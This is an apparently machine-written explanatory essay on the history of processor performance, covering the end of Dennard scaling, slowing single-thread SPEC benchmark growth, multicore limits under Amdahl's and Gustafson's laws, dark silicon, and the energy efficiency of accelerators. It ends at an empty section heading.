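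Smaller transistors still reduced the energy per switch because their capacitance kept falling. At a fixed voltage, each generation cuts that energy to about 0.7 of its previous value, so the same power supports 1.43 times as much switching. That multiple would have been about 2.9 under ideal Dennard scaling, and it was about 2 with the 0.85 voltage factor that IBM reported for the industry. Multicore chips made better use of extra transistors than a single, increasingly complex core, but they did not restore the lost improvement in energy per operation.

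### What people foresaw

The idea of using several processors in one computer was more than forty years old by then. Ghose traces it to Burroughs mainframes of the early 1960s, and traces the idea of putting two cores on one chip to a National Semiconductor controller of 1982. Computer architects began to propose general-purpose chips with several cores in the early 1990s. Moore's law and Dennard scaling both seemed to be holding, and the architects needed a use for the millions of spare transistors they expected to have.

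The best-known proposal came from Stanford University, where Kunle Olukotun and colleagues argued in 1996 for a single-chip multiprocessor, with several simple cores sharing a cache, instead of one large core. Ghose credits their paper with many of the main features of modern multicore chips. IBM's POWER4, released in 2001, was the first commercial multicore processor outside embedded devices. It had two cores at 1.1 GHz and was rated at 115 watts, so a chip could run hot even at a modest clock speed.

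By May 2004 both IBM and Sun Microsystems had dual-core server chips. Servers were a natural place to start because they often run many threads at once. Sun went further with its Niagara design, which could run 32 threads. AnandTech reported that in Sun's own demonstration, Niagara ran a single-threaded program more than four times slower than a conventional processor did.

Intel had also prepared for the switch to several cores. In *Keynote Transcript*, Otellini (2004) told developers that the company had conceived hyper-threading in 1999 as a first step towards parallelism. Hyper-threading lets a single core run two threads by sharing its circuits between them, and Intel began selling it in November 2002. Otellini expected dual-core chips to make up over 40 percent of Intel's desktop shipments and over 70 percent of its mobile shipments by the end of 2006. He also expected the move to many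 cores to let a PC do ten times as many calculations per second.

So specialists expected the successor, but the timing surprised many of them. In February 2002 the New York Times published *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, 2002). Markov notes that the industry's official roadmap at one point forecast 10 GHz processors for 45-nanometer technology, whereas actual chips ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Intel had spent money on Tejas, and it withdrew the 4 GHz Pentium only months before the planned release. Even after that cancellation, The Register expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in 2006, but that year Intel moved to the slower-clocked Core 2 Duo.

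Corcoran's 2001 report put many of the heat problems about four years away, which was nearly right. The warning was harder to recognize as correct at the time, because chipmakers had overcome earlier power problems and it was reasonable to think they might do so again. Intel's plans show that a company can be developing the next source of gains and still misjudge when the current one will run out, in this case by at least a year.

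### When did Dennard scaling end?

Many accounts date the end of Dennard scaling to between 2004 and 2006. Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said in May 2004 that "classical scaling is dead". Markov also puts the breakdown at about 2004. Anjum and colleagues say that the industry turned to multicore around 2003 and that power reached the practical limit of cooling by 2005.

Others date the end of Dennard scaling later. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a 2026 blog post, says scaling halted in 2007, when clock speeds stopped rising. The computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson say it slowed significantly in 2007 and had faded to almost nothing by 2012.

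The disagreement comes mostly from using different signs that Dennard scaling had ended. Intel's cancellations show when manufacturers stopped relying on faster clocks, a change they could make before transistor scaling had stopped completely. Hennessy and Patterson look at power per square millimeter, which can worsen gradually over several generations. If voltage falls by 5 percent in a generation instead of 30 percent, power density rises by about 84 percent at the clock speed the new transistors allow. On a strict reading, the rule has then failed, even though voltage is still falling slightly.

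By a strict standard, Dennard scaling had failed long before 2004. Chipmakers held the voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, and Anjum and colleagues note that between 1995 and 2005 the industry gave up constant power for faster clocks. New materials also make the end harder to date. Around 2007 Intel replaced the silicon dioxide under the gate with a material that allows a thicker insulating layer, which it expected to reduce leakage through the gate more than a hundredfold. This addressed electrons tunnelling through the insulator, but lowering the threshold voltage still increased leakage exponentially.

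The more useful date for the history of processor products is 2004–2005, when Intel changed its plans and dual-core PCs went on sale. For the underlying transistors, the end of Dennard scaling is more accurately described as a decline that began before then and continued into the early 2010s. The choice of date affects comparisons of growth rates before and after the end of Dennard scaling, because the first dual-core chips came after a break in 2004 but before one in 2007.

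## 2003–2026: how far the speed of a single program fell behind

After 2004, a single-threaded program could still run only as fast as one core allowed. The best-known record of that speed is in the latest edition of a standard textbook, *Computer Architecture* by Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2025). Its first chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), charts integer scores on the SPEC benchmarks relative to the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from 1978. The chapter gives these growth rates, and the doubling times are calculated from them.

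| Period | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | just under 12% | about 6 years |
| 2015 to the early 2020s | 9% | 8 years |

The score was about 6,000 in 2003, and the highest on the chart, from the early 2020s, is about 89,000. If the score had kept growing at 50 percent a year, it would have multiplied by 1.5²³, or about 11,200, between 2003 and 2026, reaching 68 million. That is about 760 times the highest measured score, partly because the chart ends a few years before 2026. If the score had grown at 9 percent a year from 89,000, it would have reached about 129,000 by 2026, and the old trend would still be more than 500 times higher.

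A factor that large depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If 40 percent a year is the fairer comparison, the shortfall is about 110-fold. At 50 percent a year, processors would have made these 23 years of progress in about seven and a half, so single-thread performance ended up roughly 15 years behind its earlier trend.

### How SPEC scores work

The scores come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit whose members include computer makers and universities. SPEC distributes a suite of test programs as source code, which testers compile and run. The integer tests include compilers, data compression and games. For each test, the tester divides a fixed reference machine's time by the new machine's time. For example, the reference machine took 37,556 seconds on one test in the 2026 suite, so a machine that finishes in 2,956 seconds gets a ratio of 12.7.

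The overall score is the geometric mean of the ratios, which for twelve tests is the twelfth root of their product. Doubling the speed on any one test raises the score by about 6 percent, however fast or slow the machine was on that test before.

SPEC replaces the suite every several years, and raw scores from different suites are not comparable. ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, found that the same machines scored roughly half as high on the 2026 suite as on the 2017 suite. To build a long series, researchers have to convert scores using machines tested on both suites. SPEC offers no formula for converting 2017 scores to 2026 scores and warns that the two will not correlate perfectly.

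Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, tested how well such conversions work. A single conversion factor explained 70 to 83 percent of the variation in scores on the newer suite. A regression that also used the old score and the machine's hardware did slightly better for two of the three transitions and slightly worse for the third, so they kept the simpler method. A poor conversion factor shifts all scores on one side of a transition by the same proportion, so it can distort measured growth across the transition but not within a suite.

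### What changed in the machines

Wang and colleagues matched about 15,000 integer speed results from four benchmark suites to data on the processors. The averages show how manufacturers changed the machines they submitted.

| Suite | Clock speed (MHz) | Cores | Cache (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 319 | 1.00 | 4.8 |
| 2000 | 2,219 | 2.44 | 11.8 |
| 2006 | 2,519 | 8.30 | 19.4 |
| 2017 | 2,571 | 16.49 | 30.8 |

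Average clock speed rose sevenfold between the first two suites but only 2 percent between the last two, while the average number of cores doubled. SPEC's main customers are server buyers, so the computers in these averages are not typical home computers. Server chips tend to have many cores with modest clock speeds.

The researchers also fitted a curve to the average score over time. On this curve, the doubling that ended in March 2004 took 29 months, and the one that ended in October 2020 took 66 months. They chose a formula in which the doubling time lengthens smoothly, so the curve could not have shown a sudden break even if one had occurred.

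### Why the scores flatter later processors

Better compilers raised libquantum scores 18-fold. Because the 2006 suite has twelve integer tests, this raised overall integer scores by about 27 percent (18^(1/12) ≈ 1.27). Wang and colleagues found that no other test had a comparable influence on the results, and SPEC dropped libquantum from the 2017 suite.

A more general problem is automatic parallelization, in which the compiler finds loops whose iterations do not depend on each other and divides them among several cores. SPEC allows this if the tester discloses it. According to Hennessy and colleagues, the fastest integer results since 2007 have all used it, which makes the speed of a single core harder to judge.

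It is hard to tell how much parallelization adds to scores. In a regression by Wang and colleagues, machines with parallelization switched on scored about nine times as high as machines without it, but the regression did not include the year of the test. Parallelization was rare on the slow machines of the 1990s, whereas 99.93 percent of the results for the 2017 suite used it, so much of the ninefold difference probably reflects other progress over the same years. There are also almost no recent results without parallelization to compare against.

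Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, tried to remove the effect of automatic parallelization from 5,052 results covering 715 processor models. He could not discard every result that used it, because none would have remained for Intel's Core i3, i5 and i7. Instead he removed the six tests that seemed to benefit most and recalculated the scores from the others. He then drew a line by eye through the results for mainstream processors.

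On Preshing's line, performance rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or about 52 percent a year, but only 4.6-fold in the next eight years, or 21 percent a year. Growth in floating-point performance, which matters for scientific simulation and 3D graphics, slowed even more, from 64 percent a year to the same 21 percent.

These figures are close to the textbook's 52 and 23 percent, and Preshing reports that putting the six tests back would not have changed his conclusions much. A rough calculation for libquantum suggests that removing its 27 percent boost would lower growth between 2003 and 2011 from 23 to about 19 percent a year, if the whole boost entered the textbook's series in that period. This inflation of the scores is far too small to hide or create the slowdown of 2003–2004, but it could matter more for the later periods, when total growth was only 9 to 12 percent a year.

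Some people in the industry were more pessimistic than the data justified. Bill Dally of Nvidia put recent single-thread growth at about 5 percent a year, and Chuck Moore of AMD presented a graph in which performance had started to fall. Preshing's results don't support either claim for mainstream processors, although the results are worse without Intel's chips. Nvidia and AMD were also investing heavily in parallel hardware.

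### Where the remaining gains came from

Three processors close to Preshing's line show how little the gains after 2004 depended on the clock.

| Processor | Date | Clock speed | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 | February 2004 | 3.2 GHz | 8.1 |
| Core 2 Duo E6300 | July 2006 | 1.87 GHz | 11.4 |
| Pentium G850 | June 2011 | 2.9 GHz | 31.7 |

The Core 2 Duo was 41 percent faster than the Pentium 4 at little more than half the clock speed, so it did about 2.4 times as much work per cycle. The G850 did about 4.3 times as much as the Pentium 4. Part of the improvement was a one-time gain from dropping the Pentium 4's very long pipeline.

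Designers also made cores wider, to start more instructions per cycle, and gave them larger caches. The Pentium 4 in the table had 28 kilobytes of the fastest cache and 1 megabyte of slower cache. Each of the fastest cores in the Apple M5 Pro, a laptop processor from 2026, has 320 kilobytes of the fastest cache and shares 16 megabytes of slower cache with five others, according to SPEC's report on the chip. Moving the circuits that control main memory onto the processor chip also reduced the time cores spent waiting for data.

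Clock speed still contributed something through short boosts. When only one or two cores are busy and the chip is cool enough, it can run them well above its nominal speed. The chart by Hennessy and colleagues includes two Xeons with a nominal speed of 3.2 GHz, one from around 2003 and the much later E-2388G, which can boost to 5.1 GHz, about 1.6 times as fast. The best score on the chart rose nearly 15-fold after 2003, so if the clock accounted for a factor of 1.6, other improvements accounted for a factor of about nine. These include wider cores, caches and faster memory, but also compilers and automatic parallelization.

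### Single cores in 2026

When SPEC (2026) released a new suite in May 2026, it added more explicitly parallel code to the integer "speed" tests so that they could use processors with many cores. In SPEC's published results, a server that ran these tests with 768 threads on 384 AMD cores scored 8.46, compared with 7.47 for a server with half as many cores, so such scores are almost useless for measuring the speed of one core.

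The throughput tests, called SPECrate, now give a better measure. They normally run many copies of each program at once, but a tester can choose to run only one. Each copy uses one thread, and SPEC disables OpenMP, which programmers use to mark code for parallel execution. The table below lists integer results from one-copy runs. The Apple score is official, but the others are estimates from ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* and from jia.je, a personal site with detailed benchmark measurements.

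| Processor | Year of release | Clock speed | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Pro | 2026 | 4.6 GHz | 7.64 | SPEC |
| Nvidia GB10 (Arm core) | 2025 | 3.9 GHz | 5.5 | ServeTheHome |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 2025 | – | about 5 | ServeTheHome |
| Intel Core Ultra 9 285HX | 2025 | – | about 5 | ServeTheHome |
| Intel Core i9-12900KS | 2022 | 5.55 GHz | 5.17 | jia.je |
| AMD EPYC 7551 | 2017 | 2.54 GHz | 1.37 | jia.je |

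The M5 Pro scored 48 percent higher than the Core i9-12900KS, Intel's fastest desktop chip of early 2022. That is about 10 percent a year over four years, close to the textbook's 9 percent. The Apple chip has a 17 percent slower clock but does almost 80 percent more work per cycle.

Progress looks worse without Apple. The 2025 chips from AMD and Intel scored no higher than the 2022 Intel chip. The comparison is slightly unfair, because ServeTheHome tested a laptop and a small desktop computer with less room for cooling, and used a different compiler. The EPYC, a server chip with a slow clock, makes progress look better than it was, because desktop processors of 2017 were already much faster on one thread.

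Differences between testers matter more now that progress is slower. Chips and Cheese, another hardware site, got an integer score for AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X on the 2017 suite that was 8.6 percent higher than AnandTech's. Faster memory explains part of the difference, and the compiler may explain some of the rest. Processors improved by that much in about ten weeks in the 1990s but now take about a year, so comparing two chips released a year apart is of little use unless the same person tested both in the same way.

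### A sharp break, then a gradual slowdown

Single-thread performance did not stall. Even at 9 percent a year, a program runs about 2.4 times as fast after ten years.

It is harder to determine whether growth dropped suddenly or declined gradually, because each method partly assumes the answer. The textbook fits separate rates to separate periods, which produces breaks, while Wang and colleagues use a smooth curve, which cannot show them. Individual processors are more informative. Between the Pentium 4 of February 2004 and the Core 2 Duo of July 2006, Preshing's adjusted scores grew by only about 15 percent a year, after eight years at about 52 percent. The E6300 was one of the slower Core 2 chips, so this somewhat understates the progress, but growth had clearly fallen a long way within two or three years. The National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011) also places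 the change at about 2004. Manufacturers' plans and private conversations with them suggested that the poor results were not an anomaly and that modest gains would continue.

Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) puts the turning point at around 2007 instead. It tracks the average machine and estimates growth within each suite, which reduces the effect of errors in the conversion factors. Growth was about 26 percent a year on the 1992 and 1995 suites, 14 percent on the next two, and 10.5 percent on the 2017 suite. The main drop came between the 1995 and 2000 suites, and growth barely changed between the two suites on either side of 2007, so these figures support an earlier turning point better than 2007. They also suggest that the average machine slowed less sharply than the fastest ones.

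Growth in single-program performance is best described as dropping sharply around 2004 and then slowing gradually, with the initial drop causing most of the shortfall. If growth had fallen from 50 to 23 percent a year in 2003 and stayed there, performance in 2026 would have been about 1/96 of what the old trend predicted. The further declines in growth after 2011 reduced performance by another factor of about 5.5.

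## 2005–2015: parallel software and the limits of adding cores

In 2005 a PC buyer could get a second core for little or no extra money, but most programs on that PC could not use it. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, remarked that year that mainstream programmers had been able to ignore parallel computing for 30 years. Until then, waiting for a faster chip had usually been easier than rewriting a program.

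### Why old programs gained little

Herb Sutter, who chaired the C++ standards committee, gave programmers the best-known warning in *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004). He expected performance gains over the next few years to come from hyper-threading, multiple cores and larger caches, and only the caches to help existing single-threaded programs.

Sutter also warned that two 3 GHz cores do not match the performance of one 6 GHz core. Even a program with several threads usually runs less than twice as fast on two cores, because the cores have to keep their caches consistent and the threads sometimes wait for each other. Many home users would still notice an improvement, he wrote, because the second core could run the spyware on their computers.

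Rewriting a program for several cores can introduce new kinds of errors. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that stands at 10. If both read the 10 before either writes its result, both write 11, and one addition is lost. This error, called a race, depends on exact timing, so tests can easily miss it. The usual protection is a lock, which lets only one thread at a time use the counter, but a thread waiting for a lock does no work.

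*A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software*, the version of Sutter's article published in Dr. Dobb's, describes programs that ran perfectly at many customer sites until one customer installed a machine with several processors. Other teams wrote parallel code that was correct but no faster, because all the threads needed the same resource. Compilers that parallelize programs automatically helped only a little. Sutter did not expect a quick fix, because he thought a new software technology needs at least seven years before most programmers can rely on it.

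Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, met for nearly two years to discuss the same problem. Their report, *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* (Asanović and colleagues, 2006), criticized the industry's plan to double the number of cores with each generation while leaving programming much as it was. Its main conclusion was that this approach might work for two to eight processors but would probably give diminishing returns at 16 and 32 (quoted in Mortimer.CA, *An Overview of Parallelism*, Slashdot). The group saw the move to multicore as a retreat from even harder problems with single processors, not a breakthrough.

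### Amdahl's law

One limit on the gain from adding cores is the part of a program that cannot run in parallel, as Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core, and 1 second of that is serial work, which only one core can do. With 64 cores, the other 99 seconds of work take 99/64, or about 1.55 seconds. The program now takes 2.55 seconds, so it runs about 39 times as fast. The serial second is now 39 percent of the run time, and 63 cores sit idle during it.

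If s is the serial share of the run time on one core and N is the number of cores, the new run time is s + (1 − s)/N of the old one, so:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s.

| Serial share | 2 cores | 8 cores | 64 cores | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 7.5 | 39.3 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.82 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.60 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.97 | 2 |

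A program that must run 10 percent of its work serially gets most of its possible speedup from the first few cores. Going from 64 to 128 cores would make it only about 7 percent faster.

John Hennessy and David Patterson give a speed-up of "about 35" for 64 processors and a 1 percent serial share, but Amdahl's law gives 39.3. A speed-up of 35 would require a serial share of about 1.3 percent. They may have read the number off a graph or allowed for overhead. The difference doesn't affect their argument that many of the cores use power without contributing much.

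Real programs vary widely in how much they gain from extra cores. *Moore's Law goes Multicore*, a preliminary draft by the MIT economist Neil Thompson, gives figures for Stata, a statistics program whose developers had already rewritten it for multicore machines. On eight cores, the median command ran 2.7 times as fast as on one, implying a serial share of 28 percent by Amdahl's formula. Logistic regression, which splits into fairly independent calculations, ran 6.5 times as fast, implying a serial share of about 3 percent. ARIMA regression, a method for data over time in which each step depends on earlier ones, ran only 1.2 times as fast, implying a share of about 81 percent. These implied shares also include the time cores lose to coordination, so they probably overstate how much of the work is serial.

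### Larger problems and unequal cores

Amdahl's law assumes the user wants to solve the same problem sooner. In 1988 John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories objected that people with bigger computers usually solve bigger problems. An engineer with 64 times as many processors might simulate airflow in finer detail instead of running the old simulation faster.

In the example above, suppose the parallel work grows 64-fold while the serial part still takes 1 second. One core would need 1 + 99 × 64 = 6,337 seconds. With 64 cores, the program takes 1 + 99 = 100 seconds, so the speed-up is 63.4. Gustafson's law puts this in general form:

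speed-up = s + (1 − s) × N

Here s is the serial share of the run time on the parallel machine, whereas in Amdahl's formula it is the share on one core. The two laws agree if s is measured the same way in both. In the larger problem, the serial second is 0.016 percent of the run time on one core, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives a speedup of 63.4.

Sutter makes a similar point with the old joke that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. They can produce nine babies in nine months, so whether the work is parallel depends on the goal. Gustafson's law applies well to scientific simulation, and similarly to a web server with more users, but it is little help to someone who wants the same spreadsheet to recalculate sooner.

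In 2008, Mark Hill and Michael Marty extended Amdahl's law to chips whose cores differ in size. They treated a chip as a fixed budget of small cores that designers can combine into larger ones. They usually assumed Pollack's rule, under which a core with 16 times the resources is four times as fast. The large core runs the serial part of a program, and all the cores share the parallel part.

The table applies their formulas to a chip with room for 64 small cores. Speed-ups are relative to one small core.

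| Design | 1% serial | 10% serial |
|---|---|---|
| 64 small cores | 39.3 | 8.8 |
| 8 medium cores, each the size of 8 small ones | 21.1 | 13.3 |
| 1 large core the size of 16 small ones, plus 48 small cores | 46.4 | 23.6 |

For example, with a 10 percent serial share, the large core cuts the serial part from 10 percent of the original run time to 2.5 percent. During the parallel part, the chip has the speed of 4 + 48 = 52 small cores, so that part takes 90/52, or about 1.7 percent. The total is 4.2 percent, so the program runs 23.6 times as fast.

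So faster single cores remained valuable even for parallel programs. But in this model, the chip's area is the only limit, and all its cores can run at once. By 2008, power was often the tighter limit.

### The dark-silicon forecast

Dark silicon is the part of a chip that has to stay switched off because powering the whole chip would exceed its power limit. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013), a revised version of a 2011 conference paper, estimated how much dark silicon there would be and how much performance multicore chips could still gain. The estimates started from a four-core Intel processor made with 45-nanometer technology in 2008 and kept the area and power of its cores fixed, at 111 square millimeters and 125 watts, for five more generations, ending with 8-nanometer technology in 2018.

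The forecast combined three models, one of which described the transistors. In its optimistic version, taken from the industry's 2010 roadmap, each generation raised frequency by an average of 31 percent and cut power by 35 percent. In the conservative version, based on projections by Borkar, the figures were 6 and 23 percent.

To model the cores, the researchers plotted the speed, area and power of 20 Intel and AMD processors and kept the most efficient designs at each speed. For the chip model, they extended Amdahl's law to include time spent waiting for memory. They applied the model to 12 parallel programs, in which between 75 and 99.99 percent of the work could run in parallel. They searched 800 chip designs, including chips with unequal cores and chips resembling graphics processors, and picked the best for each program.

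A rough calculation shows where the dark silicon comes from. In the conservative version, an 8-nanometer core runs 1.34 times as fast as the 45-nanometer original and uses 22 percent of the power, so the same 125 watts can run about 4.5 times as many cores. But after five doublings in density, the chip has room for 32 times as many, so about 86 percent would have to stay off. Designers can do better by choosing smaller, more efficient cores, and the researchers estimated that up to about half the chip would be dark.

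| Scenario | Gain over ten years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Performance doubles every generation | 32-fold | 41% |
| Optimistic forecast | 7.9-fold | 23% |
| Conservative forecast | 3.7-fold | 14% |

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues describe the shortfalls as gaps of nearly 24-fold and 28-fold. They got these figures by subtracting (32 − 7.9 and 32 − 3.7), which makes the shortfalls sound larger than they are. The target is about 4 times the projected performance in the optimistic case and about 9 times in the conservative one.

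They also tested whether power or software was the main constraint, and found that removing just one was not enough for most programs. When they raised the parallel share of the programs to 99 percent but kept the power limit, most programs sped up only about 15-fold in the optimistic version, and the best case in the conservative version was 6.3-fold. When they left the programs unchanged but allowed up to 500 watts, eight of the 12 still gained no more than tenfold. The best all-round chip in the optimistic version had 442 cores, but 35 cores gave 90 percent of its speed-up. In the conservative version 20 cores were enough, which fits the Berkeley group's warning about 16 and 32 processors.

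By a rough estimate, the gain in performance from 2008 to 2018 was within the range of the forecast. Intel's standard desktop line stayed at four cores from 2008 until late 2017 and reached eight in 2018. If the speed of each core grew by 10.5 to 14 percent a year, the rates Shape of Code found for the average machine on recent benchmark suites, it rose 2.7- to 3.7-fold over those ten years. Doubling the cores from four to eight adds a factor of about 1.5 for a program with a 10 percent serial share and 2 for a perfectly parallel one, so the total gain is between about 4-fold and 7.5-fold. The estimate is rough partly because the benchmark scores already include some automatic parallelization.

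The forecast was less accurate about timing and servers. Intel completed only three of the five expected generations by 2018, going from 45 to 14 nanometers. The title's suggestion that the multicore era might end was reasonable for desktops, where core counts barely changed for nine years, but core counts on server chips kept rising. AMD's EPYC 7551 had 32 cores in 2017, and the company's largest server chips now have 192. The researchers did not directly model server programs, which can use many cores by handling separate requests at once. Much of the other highly parallel work moved to graphics processors.

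### Firms before and after the switch

Thompson used the arrival of multicore chips to test whether faster software makes firms more productive. Once new chips no longer sped up all software equally, firms with more parallel software should have gained more. The switch was unexpected, so firms had probably not chosen their software with it in mind.

He had accounts for Swedish firms from 2001 to 2007 and a phone survey of the software used at 6,600 of their sites. To find out how parallel each type of software was, he surveyed about 300 computer scientists, of whom roughly 20 percent replied. A site's score was the simple average over the types of software it used. Thompson measured productivity as total factor productivity, which is output relative to a weighted combination of labor, capital and materials:

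productivity = sales / (labor^a × capital^b × materials^c)

The exponents are each input's share of costs. He then compared how much productivity growth changed between 2002–2003 and 2005–2007 at firms with more parallel software and at firms with less. A firm whose productivity always grows quickly doesn't skew this comparison, because its growth is high in both periods.

Thompson found that firms' annual productivity growth rose by an extra 0.75 percentage points for each additional standard deviation of parallelism. When he replaced the survey scores with simple rankings, the estimate was 0.62. The draft's conclusion gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7, which does not quite match the 0.75 estimate. Over the whole period, productivity grew 2.5 percentage points more in the most parallel third of firms than in the least parallel third, and all of the difference appeared after multicore chips arrived.

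He checked the result in several ways. He found no effect when he repeated the comparison for 2002, before the switch. The effect stayed roughly the same size when he allowed for different year-to-year changes in each industry. When he randomly reassigned firms to the groups with more and less parallel software 10,000 times, only 2.9 percent of the assignments produced a difference as large as the real one.

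These checks make a coincidence less likely, but the size of the effect is hard to explain. Dual-core PCs went on sale only in April 2005, and firms replace their computers gradually, so many of the machines in use during 2005–2007 must still have had one core. Firms spent only about 4 percent of their revenue on information technology. Under those conditions, a difference in software speed could raise growth by 0.75 points a year only if the affected programs were unusually important.

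The measure of parallelism is also crude, because it gives a rarely used program the same weight as one that a firm runs all day. Some survey questions had few answers, and respondents to a pilot survey could not say how parallel software had been in 2004, so Thompson used later ratings. Only about 35 percent of the sample had accounts complete enough for the full analysis. The direction of the result therefore seems more reliable than its size. MIT's later summary, *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), reports, without giving numbers, that firms with unsuitable software benefited much less from later chips.

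We cannot tell from the comparison whether firms with parallel software sped up or the others slowed down. But it is fairly clear that people and firms were worse off than under the old trend if they relied on demanding programs that nobody had parallelized, or that nobody could. DreamWorks, for example, used roughly twice as much computing power for each new *Shrek* film as for the one before, but its animation software could not make much use of extra cores. In 2008, after several years without the usual gains, it began an expensive rewrite with help from Intel. The new software was 70 percent faster overall, which is about one year of progress at the pre-2004 rate.

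Smaller firms usually had to wait for their software suppliers. The multicore version of Stata came out in mid-2006, and Wall Street traders who wanted Excel to run simulations in parallel waited until Office 2007. Programs that were never parallelized fell further behind. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes such applications as stuck in a "slow lane" on general-purpose chips while others move to faster, specialized ones.

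### Unused speed in existing software

Writing more efficient programs was another way to make up for slower hardware progress. According to *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2008), much of the thousands-fold gain in processor performance over the previous three decades went into new features and larger amounts of data, and some went into programming languages that are easier to use but slower to run. While hardware improved quickly, this was often a sensible trade, because programmers' time was expensive and next year's computer would make up for the lost speed.

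Charles Leiserson and colleagues at MIT measured how much rewriting a program can speed it up. They multiplied two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices (square tables of numbers) on the same 18-core machine, first with a simple Python program and then with a series of faster versions. The Python program took about seven hours and the last version took less than half a second, making it more than 62,000 times as fast.

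| Change | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the program in C | 47 |
| Dividing the loops among the cores | 7 |
| Rearranging the work to make better use of caches | 20 |
| Using instructions that process many numbers at once | 9 |

The factors multiply to about 59,000 because of rounding. Python is slow here because it determines the type of its data at every operation, whereas a C compiler does this before the program runs. Dividing the loops among 18 cores made the program only about seven times as fast, because the cores still spent much of their time waiting for memory. Better use of the caches then let the cores use more of their capacity, so the size of each factor depends partly on the order of the changes.

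Processors improving by 50 percent a year would need about 27 years to provide a 62,000-fold gain. But few programs have that much to gain. Matrix multiplication repeats the same simple operation on neatly arranged data, which suits caches and parallel hardware unusually well. Most programmers would also call a library that experts had already optimized instead of running the seven-hour version. Hennessy and Patterson guess that many programs could gain 100- to 1,000-fold.

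Amdahl's reasoning applies to these improvements too. If a program spends 20 percent of its time on matrix multiplication and the rest waiting for a database, speeding up the multiplication by a factor of 62,000 makes the whole program only 1.25 times as fast.

Most such gains, like the one from rewriting a Python program in C, also happen only once. Leiserson's final version ran at about 40 percent of the machine's theoretical peak speed, so further tuning on that machine could make the same calculation at most 2.5 times as fast. A programmer can still find an algorithm that needs fewer operations. But faster processors had improved almost all software for decades, whereas each of these improvements needs someone who understands the particular program and has a reason to work on it.

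## 2006–2026: graphics chips and other accelerators take over parallel work

While programmers were splitting ordinary software into threads, some of the heaviest parallel work moved from general-purpose processors to accelerators, which do one class of work, such as drawing images or running neural networks, with far less energy per operation. Once chips had reached their power limit, using less energy per operation was the main way to do more operations per second.

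### Where a processor's energy goes

In 2014, Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated how much energy basic operations take in 45-nanometer technology. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, used Horowitz's figures to explain the energy savings from accelerators. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. A floating-point number has a separate exponent, so it can be very large or very small.

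| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 32-bit integers | 3.1 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory on the chip | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from main memory | 640 |

Arithmetic takes little energy compared with the other steps in running an instruction. Dally estimates that a whole instruction takes about 250 picojoules on one out-of-order core in a general-purpose processor (CPU), of which a 16-bit addition accounts for 0.03 picojoules. Nearly all the energy goes to fetching and decoding the instruction, finding its inputs and deciding when to run it.

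Graphics chips use less energy on control because they do not predict branches or start work speculatively. Dally estimates their overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction. In a 2026 lecture in Singapore (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*), he put a CPU's overhead at 100 times that of a graphics chip, but his own figures suggest a ratio closer to ten.

Designers can further reduce the overhead per operation by making each instruction do more arithmetic. The table shows three instructions from successive Nvidia chips, each with the same 30 picojoules of overhead.

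| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic energy (pJ) | Overhead as share of total | Total energy per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 15.8 |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 | 83% | 4.5 |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices | 128 | 110 | 21% | 1.1 |

The matrix instruction uses about a fourteenth as much energy per operation as the simplest instruction. Dally's slides list the overheads as 2,000, 500 and 22 percent, which makes the improvement look even larger, but the first two figures seem to be percentages of the arithmetic energy alone and the last a percentage of the total energy.

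Using shorter numbers also saves energy. A multiplication circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the energy grows roughly with the square of their length. Multiplying 32-bit integers takes about 16 times as much energy as multiplying 8-bit ones. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors from short numbers well, but a bank's accounting software would not.

Reading a number from main memory takes as much energy as about 170 floating-point multiplications. A CPU's caches avoid most of these reads, but the hardware has to choose at run time which data to keep. For a neural network, the compiler can usually make this choice in advance. Many accelerators therefore have simple on-chip memories that software fills and empties on a schedule.

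The savings are visible in how designers use chip area. According to figures John Hennessy presented in January 2026, control circuits take up 30 percent of an Intel Skylake core and arithmetic circuits take up 21 percent. In the second version of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), control takes up 2 percent and arithmetic 39 percent.

### From graphics to neural networks

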